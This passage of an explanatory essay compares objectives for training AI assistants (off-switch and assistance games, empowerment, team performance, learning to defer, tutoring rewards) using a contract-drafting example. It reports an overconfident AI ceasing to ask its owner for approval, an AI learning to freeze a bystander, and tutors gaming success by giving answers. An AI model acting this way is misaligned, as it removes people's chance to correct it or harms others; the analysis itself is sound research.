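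*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) models a person who is still learning what she wants. She repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, and the AI sees her choices but not the rewards she gets. The person who does best alone isn't always the one who does best with help, because the AI can help more when a person's choices reveal what she has learned.

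### When a confident AI stops deferring

In an assistance game, the AI has a reason to consult the person because it is uncertain about the goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies when that reason disappears. In its model, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. Switching the robot off has a value of 0. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

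Suppose an AI is about to email the supply contract to the owner's customer. It believes sending the contract is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Sending it right away has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the AI waits for her approval and she never makes mistakes, she approves a good contract and stops a bad one, so waiting is worth 6.

Now suppose the AI is 90% sure the contract is good, and the owner misjudges one contract in five. Sending it is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the AI asks her first, she approves a good contract 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so asking is worth 7.2 − 0.2 = 7, and the AI should send the contract without asking.

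More generally, if the AI believes the contract is good with probability p and the owner errs at rate e, sending is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − e). Waiting is better only if e < 1 − p, meaning she errs less often than the AI expects to be wrong itself. When the AI is 90% sure, even an owner who never errs adds only 1 point, so a modest demand on her time would cancel the benefit.

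This can be the right behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But p and e are the AI's own estimates. If the AI is overconfident about what its owner wants, it will stop asking her while she could still correct it.

Later work has made the model more general without removing this limit. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for communicating and still find that an AI leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

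A defender of assistance games could reply that θ can include the owner's wish to make certain decisions herself. An AI that inferred this would leave those decisions to her even when it was sure of the answer. But the developers would then have to find out which decisions she wants to keep, and they couldn't learn that from a score for the final contract.

### Rewarding the person's influence

Empowerment avoids the need to know the goal. A person is empowered, in this technical sense, when what she does makes a difference to what happens. The usual measure is the mutual information between her action A and a later state S⁺, given the current state s:

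I(A; S⁺ | s) = average of log₂ [P(s⁺ | s, a) / P(s⁺ | s)]

The ratio compares an outcome's probability after her action with its overall probability. Suppose the owner is equally likely to choose either of two exit clauses. Her influence is 1 bit if the contract always contains the clause she picks, 0 bits if the AI inserts the same clause whatever she picks, and only 0.19 bits if the AI follows her choice three times out of four.

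*AvE* (2020) trained assistants to increase people's control over their surroundings without any information about their goals. It estimated this control by simulating random futures, which worked poorly in complicated environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) used effective empowerment, which measures the influence of people's actual actions rather than the most influence they could have, and trained a neural network to estimate it.

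They tested their method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated cook. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant scored 91 points when the assistant used the new method, 69 when it acted at random, and 39 when it tried to infer the cook's reward. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens. In one of them, the assistant learned to wait for the cook to put an onion in a pot before adding another.

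Myers and colleagues also proved that empowerment guarantees a certain level of success on average, if people's possible goals are spread evenly over all outcomes and every outcome is reachable. But each person has particular goals, which may require giving up options. The researchers give the example of a family that has a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation. An assistant trained only to keep their options open might discourage them from having a child.

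Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code while someone types. Their method, Empower, cuts off an existing program at a random point, and a language model estimates how predictable the rest is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words each have a probability of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.3, the first four have a combined probability of 0.81 and all five have 0.24. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant suggests four words and leaves the fifth to the programmer.

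The reasoning is that predictable text gives its writer little influence over what follows, so the assistant can write it without taking much influence away from her. The method requires no ratings or clarifying questions, which Ellis and colleagues consider an advantage because questions interrupt people.

A study of 18 programmers compared Empower with an untrained version of the same small model, limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use Empower. It made 38% fewer suggestions than the other assistant, and the programmers accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. They also deleted 26% less text from each accepted suggestion. These measures show that the programmers found Empower less annoying, but not that they wrote better programs with it. In a separate test with a simulated programmer, Empower's success rate was more than twice that of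 the strongest alternative when the assistant was a small Llama model.

Predictability is an imperfect guide to which decisions matter. A standard late-delivery clause may be easy to predict and still ruin the factory, while a variable name that is hard to predict may make no difference. The theory depends on how predictable the words are when the owner writes them, but Empower estimates this with a general language model that has no information about her business. Even the example programs in this study were written by another model in place of a human. Empower might therefore fill in the contract clause that she most needs to think about.

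Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) generated 400 small grid worlds in which an AI helps a user while a bystander pursues separate goals. Depending on the AI's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence than with an AI that acted at random in 27% to 96% of the worlds. Their definition counts any drop, however small, so the rates near 50% may include many trivial cases.

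The 96% result, which is harder to dismiss, came from an AI that inferred the user's goal and pursued it. When this AI could freeze the bystander for a few steps, it learned to do so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. An AI with the same powers that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's influence in only 27% of worlds. Pursuing a person's goals can therefore be worse for other people than increasing that person's influence.

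Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that counted both people's empowerment equally. It often restored the bystander's influence but significantly reduced the user's reward, so somebody has to decide how much each person counts. The same problem arises with the contract, since a clause that lets the owner leave at any time gives her more options but makes her customer's supply less certain.

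### Getting the team's decisions right

A developer could instead reward the AI for how well it and the person decide together. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, explain why this can favor a less accurate AI. In their model, the AI gives a recommendation with a confidence level, and the person either accepts it or solves the problem herself. A correct decision earns 1, a mistake loses β, and solving the problem takes effort worth λ. If she solves problems correctly with probability a, she should accept the recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

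a − λ/(1 + β)

Suppose the customer returns the contract with 100 small changes, and an AI labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. The owner never makes mistakes, but checking a change takes effort worth half a point. If a correct label earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, she should accept a label without checking it when the AI's confidence is at least 75%.

Suppose one AI is 74% sure of every label. She checks them all and earns 0.5 points per change. Another AI is 95% sure of half its labels and guessing on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right. She accepts the confident half, which earns 0.9 points per change, and checks the others for 0.5, so she averages 0.7. If both AIs' confidence matches their accuracy, the second is right less often than the first (72.5% of the time versus 74%) but helps her more, because she knows when she can rely on it.

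Bansal and colleagues then trained simple models on the team's expected payoff, using two artificial datasets and four real ones from lending, criminal justice and hospital care. This usually raised the expected payoff, which depends on how much confidence the models place in the correct answer. But the payoff calculated by counting right and wrong decisions fell on all four real datasets. The paper therefore makes a stronger case against accuracy as the training target than for this method as the alternative. Bansal and colleagues also assumed that people follow the acceptance rule perfectly, and tested no real people.

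People may not respond to advice in a simple, predictable way. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) describes a trade-off between making up for a person's weaknesses and agreeing with her. Its objective for the human-AI team includes a model of how she combines the AI's recommendation with her own judgment. To train on that objective, a developer needs data on what people decide before and after seeing advice.

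In other methods the AI decides when to involve the person. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, trained a model to make predictions and to choose when to consult an expert. The objective is

average of q × (u_with − c) + (1 − q) × u_without

where q is 1 if the AI consults the expert and 0 if it doesn't, u_with and u_without are the values of the resulting decisions, and c is the price of asking. Developers more often train the AI to be accurate alone and add a rule for consulting people afterward. Training both together lets the AI concentrate on the cases it will have to handle.

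For example, the researchers trained models to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides. Training the AI to work with pathologists cut its error rate in this group from 29% to zero. The AI made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always judged correctly, but the overall loss for the AI and pathologists together, which counts errors and a penalty for consulting a pathologist, fell by 2%. The test had only 127 slides, so the exact figures are uncertain.

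Training for teamwork helped less as the models grew. On a galaxy classification task, it reduced the overall loss by an average of 39% with the simplest model but about 9% with larger ones. All of these models were tiny by current standards, and a model that can learn every part of a task gains less from specializing. The benefit grew when some mistakes were worse than others. Even a large model would lack facts that only the owner knows.

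In learning to defer, the AI hands the whole decision to an expert when it expects the expert to do better. Training this directly is hard because a small change in the model usually changes no decisions, so it doesn't show how to improve. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provides a smoother training objective that in theory leads to the same best choices. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers several experts, where the best choice is the expert with the lowest sum of expected error and consultation fee.

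*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) explicitly allows the expert to be another model instead of a person. Suppose the owner misjudges 5% of clauses and the penalty for asking her is 0.1, while a second AI misjudges 10% and the penalty for asking it is 0.01. The totals are 0.15 and 0.11, so the first AI should ask the second AI instead of the owner. An objective based on team performance keeps people involved only while their accuracy justifies the penalty for asking them.

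### Testing the person later, without the AI

The evidence of skill loss among programmers suggests another reward, how well the person performs once she no longer has the AI. Tutoring is the obvious place to try it. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of research on AI tutors, points out that a tutor tuned to give direct answers can score high on completing tasks and low on teaching.

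Researchers have trained some AI tutors on rewards close to this one. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) collected several possible tutor messages at each point in a conversation. A model trained to imitate students predicted whether each message would lead to a correct reply, and GPT-4o judged whether it followed good teaching practice. The team then used DPO to train a small Llama model to prefer the better messages. This made simulated students more likely to reply correctly, but a student may give a correct next reply only because the tutor gave a big hint.

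*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a simulated student and rewarded the tutor for both the student's success and good teaching. Rewarding success alone would not have been enough, because a tutor can raise it just by revealing the solution. The paper acknowledges that measuring real learning would require a delayed test on new problems. *TeachLM* (2025) trained models to imitate real conversations between students and tutors, and left measuring longer-term learning to future work. Neither system learned from how real students later performed on their own.

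Delay and noise in the test scores are both obstacles. Reflection completed Beam's rollouts in four weeks, so a test one month after each conversation would have produced its first result after training had ended. If test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and a better tutor raises the average by 2, a developer would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Comparing two versions would therefore take more than 3,100 people. Some would skip the later test, and others would have practiced with a different AI in the meantime.

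Reusing old data is one way to spend less. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes training an AI on existing records of people making decisions with different kinds of AI help. The AI learns when to offer each kind, and its reward can include how much the person learned. This avoids running a new experiment for every change to the model. However, the records must already include a measure of learning, and the AI can't learn much about kinds of help that nobody tried.

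Developers could also look for early signs of learning. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, Bianchi, Zou and Zhou (2026) studied 139 people in one problem-solving game and 111 in another. People did better on their own afterward when the AI had explained the current state of the problem, and worse when it had told them what to do next. Developers could reward a model for such explanations immediately. But these are correlations, and people who ask for the next move may already be struggling. A model trained on this signal might also learn to give unnecessary explanations.

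Even a perfect measure of later performance could reward the wrong behavior. An AI might withhold an easy answer to make a user practice, even when she has a deadline and doesn't want to learn. It could also teach skills that matter only on the test. Developers would have to decide which skills are worth keeping. For contracts, noticing a dangerous clause probably matters more than typing out a clause.

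### The same contract under each objective

Suppose the factory owner makes her original two-sentence request again.

An AI trained on an assistance game would ask about the late-delivery penalty, because a wrong guess could do serious harm and her answer would reveal part of her goal. It would probably choose the courts itself if it was fairly sure she didn't mind. After fifty contracts it might know her preferences well enough to stop asking. That would save her time, but the AI could also keep using her old limit on penalties after her finances had changed.

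An AI trained to empower her would write the routine passages and leave her the choices that most affect what she can do later. Of the four, only this AI is rewarded directly for her choices making a difference. It would favor generous exit clauses, perhaps more generous than her customer would accept. Unless it looked far enough ahead to count what she could do with the income, it might even discourage her from signing, since any supply contract commits the factory to deliveries.

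An AI trained for team performance would divide the clauses according to who was likely to get them right. It would choose the courts itself and ask her about the penalty, because she knows her finances. If her accounting software could estimate a safe penalty almost as well and with less trouble, the AI would consult the software instead, and she might never learn there was a decision to make.

An AI rewarded for how well she later performs without it would have her estimate a safe penalty from last year's shipping records, and then point out what she had missed. This contract would take her longer, and the AI would receive its reward only when she negotiated another one without its help. If she never did, she would have spent an afternoon learning a skill she didn't need.
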